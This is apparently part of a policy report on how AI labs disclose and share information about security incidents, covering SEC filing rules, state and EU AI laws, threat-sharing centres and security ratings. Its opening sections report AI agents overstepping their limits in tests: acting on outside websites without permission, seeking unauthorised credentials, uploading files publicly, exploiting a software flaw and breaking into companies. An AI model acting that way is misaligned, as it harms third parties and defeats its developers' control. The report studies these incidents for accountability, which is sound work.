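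OpenAI said it had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model pursued aims its developers did not intend, and had handled it like earlier research findings of that kind. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction, because the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company. But the agents in the misalignment case had still acted on a stranger's website without permission, and the choice of category determined whether anyone outside OpenAI would hear about it.

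On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, the earliest from October 2025. In some, models had looked for login credentials they were not authorised to use or had uploaded files to public websites. People who knew only about the Hugging Face attack would have thought such behaviour much rarer than it was. In a letter to the company, US senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee's remark, reported in *Time*, that "externally, this feels like a big warning shot". The employee contrasted this with related incidents inside the company (Blumenthal 2026).

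### Do the reasons for delay hold up?

OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack disappointed many people who work on AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the attack, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a transcript. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company was still investigating (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

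OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first statement. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, published an independent report on the models' behaviour the same day. The wait made the account better, because the events of May and June would have been hard to reconstruct in a week. But OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible the day after it found out. An unfinished investigation is a good reason to delay the full account, but not to delay disclosing that an incident happened.

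Short early notices are sometimes incomplete. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The omission did little harm because the company had described its findings as preliminary.

Protecting victims is a better reason to withhold details than to stay silent. Anthropic published three days after it began contacting the affected organisations, while it was still trying to reach one of them, and it named none. Irregular said one victim's site lacked several common protections, so naming that victim could have led other attackers to the same weaknesses. They would have learned very little from hearing that an unnamed company had been a victim.

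Disclosure needs more care when a flaw hasn't been fixed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but it didn't name the product until a week later. It had told the vendor about the flaw before publishing anything. The delay may have kept attackers from looking for the flaw that week, but it may also have kept other users of the software from taking precautions.

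None of this explains Google's seven-week delay well. Irregular had fixed its test environment before the end of July, and Anthropic had shown that a lab could report such incidents without exposing the victims. Google may have needed time to help the affected companies repair their systems, but it could have said so in August instead of leaving a newspaper to decide when the news came out.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which accompanied the six cases of 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case, and that OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other companies generally go on a slower track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further.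 Had Google followed the same rules after hearing from Irregular, the limit of 12 business days would have expired by about 18 August, but the slower track could have allowed it to wait until September.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that a change in the law would last longer. One limit is that a company's own leaders make the decision. An OpenAI employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership, but OpenAI's executives decided to keep the 2023 theft quiet.

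The new framework would not cover that theft anyway, because it applies to misbehaviour by models rather than break-ins by people. The labs disclosed most of the Irregular incidents themselves, but those incidents had outside victims, whom the labs had to contact and who could have spoken to the press. When a thief copies a lab's own secrets, the lab may have nobody outside the company to notify, and it can keep the theft secret as long as its staff don't talk.

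## Laws that require security incidents to be reported

Most data breach laws would not require a lab to report the theft of its own secrets. Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal information has been stolen, but model weights and research notes are not personal information. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker who breached the company in 2023 had taken no customer data, so the company had nobody to notify under these laws. Five newer sets of rules come closer to covering the theft of a lab's secrets.

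| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | An incident that would matter to a reasonable investor | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | The Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes it | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that leads to death or injury; some other serious events | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Not the individual reports |
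| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office within the state's financial regulator | Not the individual reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident; the code includes theft of weights | Five days for theft of weights | The European AI Office | No |
| US critical infrastructure rule (CIRCIA), once final | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | The cybersecurity agency CISA | No |

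### Four business days for listed companies

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees publicly traded American companies, adopted two cybersecurity disclosure requirements. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports, requires companies to disclose material incidents. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain, requires them to describe every year how they manage cybersecurity risks and how their directors and executives oversee that work.

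The definition of an incident is broad. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a joint letter from five banking and securities associations that want both requirements repealed, quotes it as any unauthorised occurrence that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a company's systems or the information in them. The definition includes systems that the company uses but does not own, so copying a lab's weights from a rented cloud server would qualify, and only materiality would be in doubt.

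A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When the consequences are uncertain, the Supreme Court's test weighs how likely they are against how large they would be. The SEC also expects companies to consider harm that is hard to quantify, such as damage to their reputation. The four-day deadline starts when the company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must decide without unreasonable delay.

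The filing has to cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It can leave out technical details that would hamper the response, so a lab could report that a thief had copied its weights without describing the flaw the thief used.

A company can also delay the filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases 60 more. According to SIFMA, a company seeking a delay must promptly contact the FBI or another federal agency and describe the incident in detail. A listed lab that wanted to keep a theft from the public on these grounds would therefore have to tell the government. OpenAI did not do so after its 2023 incident.

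The closest precedent for stolen weights is probably the 2025 break-in at F5, an American maker of networking equipment. According to its Form 8-K, F5 learned on 9 August that attackers working for a state had copied some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on 12 September, and F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. It released security updates the same day, so customers could install them as soon as they learned of the theft.

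### Which labs have to file

These rules have applied to the owners of Google and Meta from the start, and two more lab owners joined them in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic began the process of going public in June, and the rules do not apply to it while it stays private.

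A publicly listed lab may not have to disclose a security incident, because whether the incident is material depends on the size of the company. Suppose a lab's weights are stolen and there is a 10 percent chance that a competitor will use them to take $20 billion off the lab's market value. The expected loss is $2 billion. A lab worth $20 billion would almost certainly have to file, because that is a tenth of its value. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports the value at which Anthropic began trading, and the same loss would be about 0.13 percent of it.

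Anthropic might still have to file, since investors would want to know that its security had failed. But the test concerns shareholders. If the stolen model could help somebody make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares, and that harm would count only to the extent that it affected the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

An incident at Google in 2026 shows how much can fall below the reporting threshold. Gemini broke into three companies during tests, and the public heard about it from a newspaper, even though Google's parent company had been publicly traded for more than 20 years.

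### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares, a company must publish a prospectus that warns investors of the main risks. Anthropic's warnings were unusually long, filling about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and reports that outsiders have tried to copy, distil or extract the company's models. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned models working inside the company could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

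Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic admits that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Zhou adds that the company had voluntarily disclosed failures to comply with export controls. The prospectus also says that in 2025 a hacking group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The hackers misused Anthropic's product but did not break into the company itself.

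Investors learn less about Anthropic's defences from these warnings than from its August 2026 risk report, which named the attackers its safeguards do not cover. Every leading lab could truthfully write that its weights are a target. A company lists risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later accuse it of hiding them, which encourages it to mention every risk but quantify few of them.

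But such warnings do create a legal constraint. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and kept quiet about it while its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that a company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it already has. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million. If Anthropic discovered a serious theft, it could not safely keep telling investors only that one might happen.

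Anthropic should have to be more specific in its first annual report, due in 2027, because Item 106 applies to annual reports.

### What the AI laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a model's weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so theft alone does not count. The list also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

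Because the rule requires an injury, it is least useful before an attack, when a warning would help most. A lab has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But on a literal reading, a lab that expected a thief to use its stolen model in an attack next week would not have to report the theft until the attack hurt somebody. Even then, the lab might not know that it had to report, because it cannot monitor a stolen copy.

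California exempts the incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of them each year. SB 53 separately requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they protect unreleased weights, although they can redact details for security reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required labs to report the theft of weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and apparently follows California's in requiring injury. It gives labs 72 hours to report, a shorter deadline than California's.

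The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a theft with no visible harm would not obviously qualify. But the code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights by a thief or by the model itself.

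The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The act binds all five companies, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking it.

CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, became law in 2022 but doesn't require any reports until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and then postponed the final version to May 2026. In April 2026 SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, still described the obligations as "forthcoming". The proposal covers larger organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to the leading labs. They would have to report incidents that cause a "substantial loss of confidentiality",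 which describes stolen weights well, even if nobody is hurt.

### A theft with no visible harm

Suppose a lab discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that somebody has copied the weights of its best model. The model is on sale in Europe and the United States, and the lab has signed the EU's code. It does not know who the thief is, and there is no sign that anybody has used the copy.

| Rule | Listed lab | Unlisted lab | Would the public learn of it? |
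|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Tells the AI Office by 6 February | The same | No |
| CIRCIA, if a final rule is in force | Tells CISA by 4 February | The same | No |
| US securities rules | Files within four business days if it decides that the theft is material | No duty | Yes, if the lab files |
| SB 53 | No duty unless somebody is hurt | The same | No |
| RAISE Act | Probably no duty unless somebody is hurt | The same | No |

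If the listed lab decides on 8 February that the theft is material, it has to file by Friday 12 February. If it received every available postponement, the public would find out by 12 June. If the lab decides that the theft is not material, it does not have to file, and outsiders could not question the decision because they would not know about it.

An unlisted lab whose model was stolen would never have to tell the public. Without a final CIRCIA rule, it would not have to tell any American agency either, but it would have to notify the EU's AI Office within five days. The European duty would be less clear if the model was unreleased, as labs' newest and most valuable models often are, because the AI Act's obligations apply to models that a company has put on the European market.

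Suppose the thief then uses the model in August in an attack that injures people, and the lab finds out. The lab would have 15 days to report to California and 72 hours to report to New York, six months after it could have warned both states.

All of these duties begin when a lab discovers an incident or comes to believe one has occurred, so a lab with poor monitoring has fewer reports to make. Anthropic found its three incidents of 2026 only because it chose to search its old tests. A company that expected to have to report whatever it found might be less willing to search, unless the law also required it to.

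### The banks' case against the securities rules

In January 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, began a review of Regulation S-K. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) asked for ideas on how to focus on material information and avoid making companies disclose anything else. In SIFMA's letter, the five associations replied that the SEC should abolish both cybersecurity requirements.

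The associations object to Item 106 because no other type of risk has such a detailed rule, and because they think the disclosures help attackers. For example, many companies name the executive responsible for a particular security process, so a criminal knows whom to impersonate. The associations also complain that companies have begun to copy one another's descriptions, which now all sound alike.

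The last two complaints weaken each other, because a paragraph that could describe any company gives a thief little useful information. Executives' roles are also easy to find elsewhere, and Item 106 does not require companies to name the engineers who can approve a transfer of weights.

The objections to Item 1.05 are stronger:

- Four business days may end while the attacker is still inside the network. A public filing tells the attacker that the company knows, and tells other criminals that its defenders are busy.
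- The company has to commit itself to an account before it has the facts. Shareholders can then sue over the mistakes, and insurers may use the filing to refuse a claim.
- Criminals use the rule for blackmail by threatening to report victims to the SEC. The ransomware group ALPHV did report one, the software company MeridianLink, in November 2023, about a month before companies had to comply with the rule.
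- The national security delay is hard to obtain in time, especially for small companies or when the federal government has shut down.

The associations would prefer to report incidents to regulators in confidence. Financial institutions already face at least ten separate federal requirements to do this, and the associations think a public filing adds little except danger. Their argument is reasonable for banks, which have regulators to report to. But an American lab whose weights have been stolen may have no duty to tell any US agency. If the SEC abolished Item 1.05, it would remove the only specific rule under which the public might learn of the theft, and nothing would replace it.

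Their fallback proposal would have much the same result. If the SEC keeps Item 106, they want it to count only incidents that disrupt or degrade a company's operations, as a rule for banks does, and only systems within the company's control. A bank whose payments fail has a serious incident under that test. A lab whose weights have been copied can keep running, so the theft would fail the first part of the test, and it would also fail the second if the thief took the weights from a cloud provider's machine.

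The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other asset owners, supported the SEC's proposal in 2022. The main argument for a fixed reporting requirement is that companies otherwise choose when to disclose an incident, and those with the worst news have the most reason to wait. Investors also cannot compare companies if one files within a week and another mentions a similar incident a year later.

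### What the filings have revealed

The evidence so far partly supports both sides. SIFMA reports that filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025. It also reports that companies made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01, an optional heading for other news, after an SEC official clarified the rules in May 2024. The associations take this as proof that companies will disclose incidents without a special requirement.

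But the official had told companies to make that change. Many had been using Item 1.05 for incidents they did not consider material, and he pointed out that it was meant only for material ones. The figures therefore reflect companies moving minor incidents to the right heading. Nobody knows how many serious incidents companies kept secret, so the figures cannot show whether they would disclose such incidents voluntarily.

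Early filings often gave little detail. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 of them, from 48 companies, and found that fewer than one in ten described the incident's material effects. Some were still valuable. In January 2024, a week after detecting an attack, Microsoft reported under Item 1.05 that Russian state hackers had read the email of senior executives. In March it added that the hackers had since used what they found to reach some of its source code. Microsoft said the attack had not materially affected its operations, so if it had read the rule strictly, it might never have published the first notice.

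The SEC had not proposed weakening or repealing either requirement by the summer. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) describes the SEC's proposals from that spring, including optional half-yearly reporting and the repeal of rules on climate disclosure, and lists none on cybersecurity. Item 106 may still change. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* includes a suggestion to simplify it so that it does not result in "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". People who want labs to disclose more would regard that pressure as one of the main benefits of disclosure.

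### Anthropic's proposal to report theft itself

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. Its list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's, except that it would include unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them, even if nobody was hurt.

A lab would have to tell a designated agency within 15 days of discovering a theft or learning facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The agency would share the report with other parts of the government and the national laboratories, and the report would be exempt from public records laws. In the example above, both labs would have to report by 16 February whether or not they were listed. The government would then know that an unknown party had a dangerous model while there was still time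 to prepare.

The 15-day deadline is hard to justify. The EU's code already commits Anthropic to reporting stolen weights within five days, and a thief can copy or sell a model many times in the ten days after that. A short first notice with a fuller report later would warn the agency sooner without forcing the lab to guess at details.

The framework does not require labs to announce a theft publicly, but its risk-reporting requirement might have that effect. Every six months, labs would have to publish a report that lets readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the lab's information. Readers would struggle to do so without knowing that the weights had been stolen. The lab could redact the theft if disclosing it would materially harm public safety, model security or national security, but it would have to note what kind of information it had removed.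 An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and could publicly criticise the redactions.

Anthropic proposes a similar division for information about defences. A lab would describe its security programme to the public in general terms and give the agency detailed documents on request. It would also have to test its defences regularly and tell the agency what categories of weakness the testers found and how far repairs had progressed. No US securities or state AI law described above requires this. It would partly solve the problem that a lab with poor monitoring has nothing to report.

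The proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test matters because a lab can have a dangerous model before it earns much from AI. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, whereas California caps its fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

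The definition of theft is still narrow. It covers weights but not research secrets, so the 2023 break-in at OpenAI would not count. The contractors' use of an exposed key to reach Anthropic's own models in 2026 would not count either, because they did not copy the models. Research secrets are harder to write into a law, since a lab cannot report every conversation in which an engineer may have said too much. Hacking into a lab's internal systems and copying documents is easier to define, and the law could treat that as an incident too.

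## Sharing threat information in confidence

Reporting laws require a lab to inform an authority after a security incident. A presentation on NIST's website describes such reporting as one-way, typically from industry to a regulator. This reporting does little to help other labs, which the same thieves may be attacking at the same time. In threat sharing, organisations that face the same attackers exchange information, and they can start before any of them has lost anything. Members of a sharing group promise not to pass the information on, so a lab can warn organisations that can use the warning without making it public.

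### How banks share warnings

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organization whose members exchange threat information in confidence. In a 1998 directive, President Clinton encouraged American industries to set up ISACs, and the financial sector founded its own, FS-ISAC, in 1999. FS-ISAC says its members, in more than 75 countries, hold a combined $100 trillion in assets. In a fact sheet, FS-ISAC (2016) said that it had about 7,000 member institutions and that they could submit reports anonymously or under their own names.

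Under its *Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC writes alerts based on members' reports and distributes them without naming the source. Every item carries a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling system common in cybersecurity. Red information is for a tightly controlled audience, amber for organisations that need it, green for the wider professional community, and white (now often called clear) for anyone. Members may not pass red or amber information outside the membership.

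FS-ISAC's *FAQs* describe a sharing system with submission forms for different kinds of threat, automatic scoring of each report's trustworthiness, and analysts who connect related reports.

Here is how a similar center might handle a report from an AI lab. Suppose an attacker posing as a chip supplier's technician persuades an engineer at the lab to run a program. The program contacts a server abroad and starts searching for the machines that store the model weights. The lab stops it the same afternoon.

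1. The lab writes down what others can search for: the server's address, a digital fingerprint of the program and the false technician's story. It leaves out its own name, how far the attacker got and which alarm went off. It labels the report amber and submits it anonymously.
2. Software at the center compares the address with other records and scores the report. An analyst notices that another member reported the same server two weeks earlier.
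3. The center sends every member an alert that names neither source. Members' security software can read the alert and block the server automatically.
4. A second lab searches its old network records and finds that one of its laptops contacted the server nine days ago. It disconnects the laptop and sends in its own report.
5. The second lab wants to warn its cloud provider, which is not a member. The amber label forbids this, so the lab asks the center to contact the original source, which agrees to release the address and the fingerprint but not the story.

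The alert mostly describes the attacker and reveals almost nothing about how the first lab protects its weights, so sharing it involves much less of a trade-off than publishing a security design.

### Small groups and large ones

Anonymity works better for banks than it would for labs. In a center with 7,000 members, a recipient has almost no chance of guessing the source of an alert, but in a center with six, each recipient can rule itself out and has a one-in-five chance. A detail such as the name of the chip supplier might narrow the choice to one.

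A center could also admit cloud providers, chip makers and data-labelling firms. This would make it harder to tell which member an alert came from, and would warn more of the companies that thieves break into to reach the labs. But each new member is another place where an alert can leak. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker read its alerts, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent with six members (1 − 0.99⁶) and 63 percent with 100.

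A threat-sharing center with many members should assume that capable states read its alerts. A state that sees its server listed in an alert will abandon the server and know that somebody noticed the attack. The alert is still useful because it forces the state to replace the server, and members can search their old records for contact with it. A leak would reduce the value of a lab's own detection rules far more, so they don't belong in a widely distributed alert.

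### Why members prefer to receive

Sharing takes staff time and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a lab loses 2 points by sending a report and gains 5 by receiving one. The table shows one lab's gain, depending on whether it and another lab share.

| | The other lab shares | The other lab withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab shares** | 3 | −2 |
| **The lab withholds** | 5 | 0 |

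Each lab is better off by 2 if it keeps quiet, whatever the other lab does. But if both keep quiet, each ends up with nothing, when each could have had 3 if both had shared.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed a fuller version of this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, companies that share information can reach the same level of security for less money, but they also spend less, so their defences can end up stronger or weaker. Without some incentive to contribute, each company tries to rely on the others' spending and refuses to share.

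Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when customers can easily switch between competing products. This is largely true of the leading labs. Labs also have a reason to protect their competitors that banks lack, because a model stolen from one lab could compete with every lab's products and might bring new regulation for all of them.

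Evidence on contributions supports the pessimists, though it comes from a government exchange rather than an ISAC. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs an automated system for sharing technical indicators of attacks. In 2018, by the department's count, about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving its data and only six were contributing any. The department's inspector general later found that the volume of shared indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, in part because one large contributor had stopped sharing. Companies may share more with peers they know than with a government system, but these figures show that an exchange with many recipients can depend on very few contributors.

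One remedy is to require members to contribute, as the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, does. But it is easier to enforce a quota for the quantity of contributions than for their value. A lab could meet the quota by sharing hundreds of IP addresses from routine scans without disclosing an embarrassing break-in.

### What exists for AI labs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main working channel. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX was not a member. In March 2025, all the members signed an information-sharing agreement that the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary and between firms.

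The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members can share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The second is threats, which include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, so the invented report above would fit here. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning dangerous things a model turns out to be able to do.

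Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the organisation spent the first year designing the system and putting it into operation. At least one exchange has become public. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the channel to share methods of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. Competitors can easily share information about distillation because all three labs are victims of it and none has to admit that somebody broke into its network. The exchange shows that the channel works against a common outside enemy, but it is not evidence that labs tell one another about their own failures.

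The four labs in the Irregular incidents, for example, all belonged to the Forum, yet according to the published accounts, the warnings passed through Irregular. The labs may have used the Forum as well. But a fault in a supplier's test environment doesn't clearly fit any of the Forum's three categories, which mostly concern models and the people attacking them.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader effort, an AI-ISAC that would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. Protecting labs' weights would be only part of its work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that DHS would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the national cyber director's office. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue"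 and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center does not appear to have launched since.

Labs can already voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems to the government through CISA, whose January 2025 playbook explains how to do so and what the agency does with the information (CISA, 2025). But CISA's role has become less certain. The White House left the agency out of the AI task force it announced in October, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could hinder the group's work with infrastructure operators.

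International promises are even vaguer. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text and lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta.

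The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" but agree only to "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They name no body to send the alerts, no deadline and no list of recipients. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth, and the wording on alerts supports that criticism.

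| Channel | Who would share | Status in early December 2026 | Exchanges that are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Operating | Methods of detecting distillation |
| CISA's playbook | Companies and the US government | Available since January 2025 | None identified |
| AI-ISAC | US infrastructure companies, labs, government | Under discussion when last reported | None |
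| Paris Call alerts | Governments and companies that signed | A promise to explore the idea | None |

### The legal shield

Companies have long told Congress that they would share more threat information if they could not be sued for it. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat with one another or with the federal government. The protection extends to antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

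The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives the current end date as 11 December 2026. Bills to extend it until 2035 have support from both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked them because he wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) describes how business groups have been trying to get round him by adding a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill.

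The legal uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the law's status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. Established groups have contracts, routines and lawyers who know the risks, whereas AI labs are more like the newcomers he was worried about.

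The shield also covers some of the labs' information more clearly than the rest. A hostile server's address is plainly a sign of a cyber threat. Daniel thought the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks. A warning that a new model can help design a weapon is harder to describe as a cyber threat, so information about the Forum's "capabilities of concern" may get little protection.

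Other protections have shrunk. DHS recently replaced a council in which companies could discuss incidents with officials. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the new council does not give participants the liability protection that the old one did. On 12 November, the White House task force discussed how to let infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes reports that it had not adopted a rule.

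Exchanging technical warnings would probably be lawful even without the 2015 act. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that they did not regard antitrust law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Private citizens can still sue, however. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

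The suit is not about threat sharing, and a list of hostile servers has nothing to do with how fast labs release products. Sharing the other kinds of information carries more legal risk. Suppose one lab tells its competitors that its new model can break into banks, and three of them postpone similar models the following week. Each may have decided alone, but a plaintiff could present the warning as the start of an agreement. Labs can reduce this risk by exchanging technical facts through an independent body, not discussing prices or release dates, and recording their reasons for any delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one, which is probably true of warnings about thieves.

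### What the public gets from it

Confidential sharing gives labs and governments more information but does not help anyone else judge a lab's security. A member that learned from the alerts that a competitor was careless could not say so under the rules. Labs that discover a shared weakness also have a common interest in keeping it quiet. And a lab under criticism can reply that it has informed the appropriate people, which outsiders cannot check.

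The objection is correct about judgement, but people benefit from a prevented theft whether or not they hear about it. The second lab in the example found the compromised laptop because of the alert. If the alert had been public, the attacker would have known to hide at the same moment. Sharing is therefore worthwhile even if it does nothing for accountability, as long as labs and governments do not offer it as a replacement for disclosure.

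A sharing body could also publish some facts about itself at little risk. The most useful would be the number of members that contributed reports during the year, since a total of sixty could mean ten from each of six labs or all sixty from one of them. It could also publish how long it usually takes to turn a report into an alert. Once the attackers' servers are no longer in use, it could release old alerts so that outside researchers could check whether they contained useful information.

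## Rating a lab's security from outside

Customers, insurers and others outside the sharing groups can use ratings to compare labs. Some companies sell security scores based on what anyone can observe over the internet, and they don't need permission from the organisations they score. Researchers and campaign groups instead grade the safety policies that labs publish.

### How commercial ratings work

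Two of the best-known rating services are Bitsight and SecurityScorecard. In a conference presentation, SecurityScorecard (2020) put its coverage at more than a million companies and divided the work into four steps:

1. Collect data about computers connected to the internet.
2. Work out which company each computer belongs to.
3. Judge what each finding suggests about the company's security.
4. Combine the findings into a score.

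Bitsight checks, for example, whether a company has set up its email so that criminals cannot easily forge its address, and whether its websites encrypt traffic properly. It also looks for unnecessary open ports, where a computer accepts connections from the internet. Bitsight does not try to break in, and anyone with the right technology could collect the same data.

Bitsight's rating is a number between 250 and 900, according to BSI's *BitSight Security Ratings*. Bitsight updates the rating daily, using a year of data, according to its *Ratings methodology* (2024). Signs that malware has infected a company's machines, such as spam coming from its network, make up 27 percent of the score. Bitsight groups the remaining evidence under diligence, user behaviour and public disclosures.

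The second step, matching organisations to their internet addresses, is harder than it looks. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used the registries that record who holds each block of addresses. The software company Evernote had 520 addresses registered in its own name. But the city of Mansfield, Ohio, rented space for its website from a hosting company, so the researchers had to use the host's whole network, which the city shared with many other customers.

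AI labs resemble Mansfield more than Evernote. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a scanner that relied on registries would assign many of the machines Anthropic uses to those companies. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, because a score for Google covers a vast network, most of which has nothing to do with the lab.

### How well the scores predict breaches

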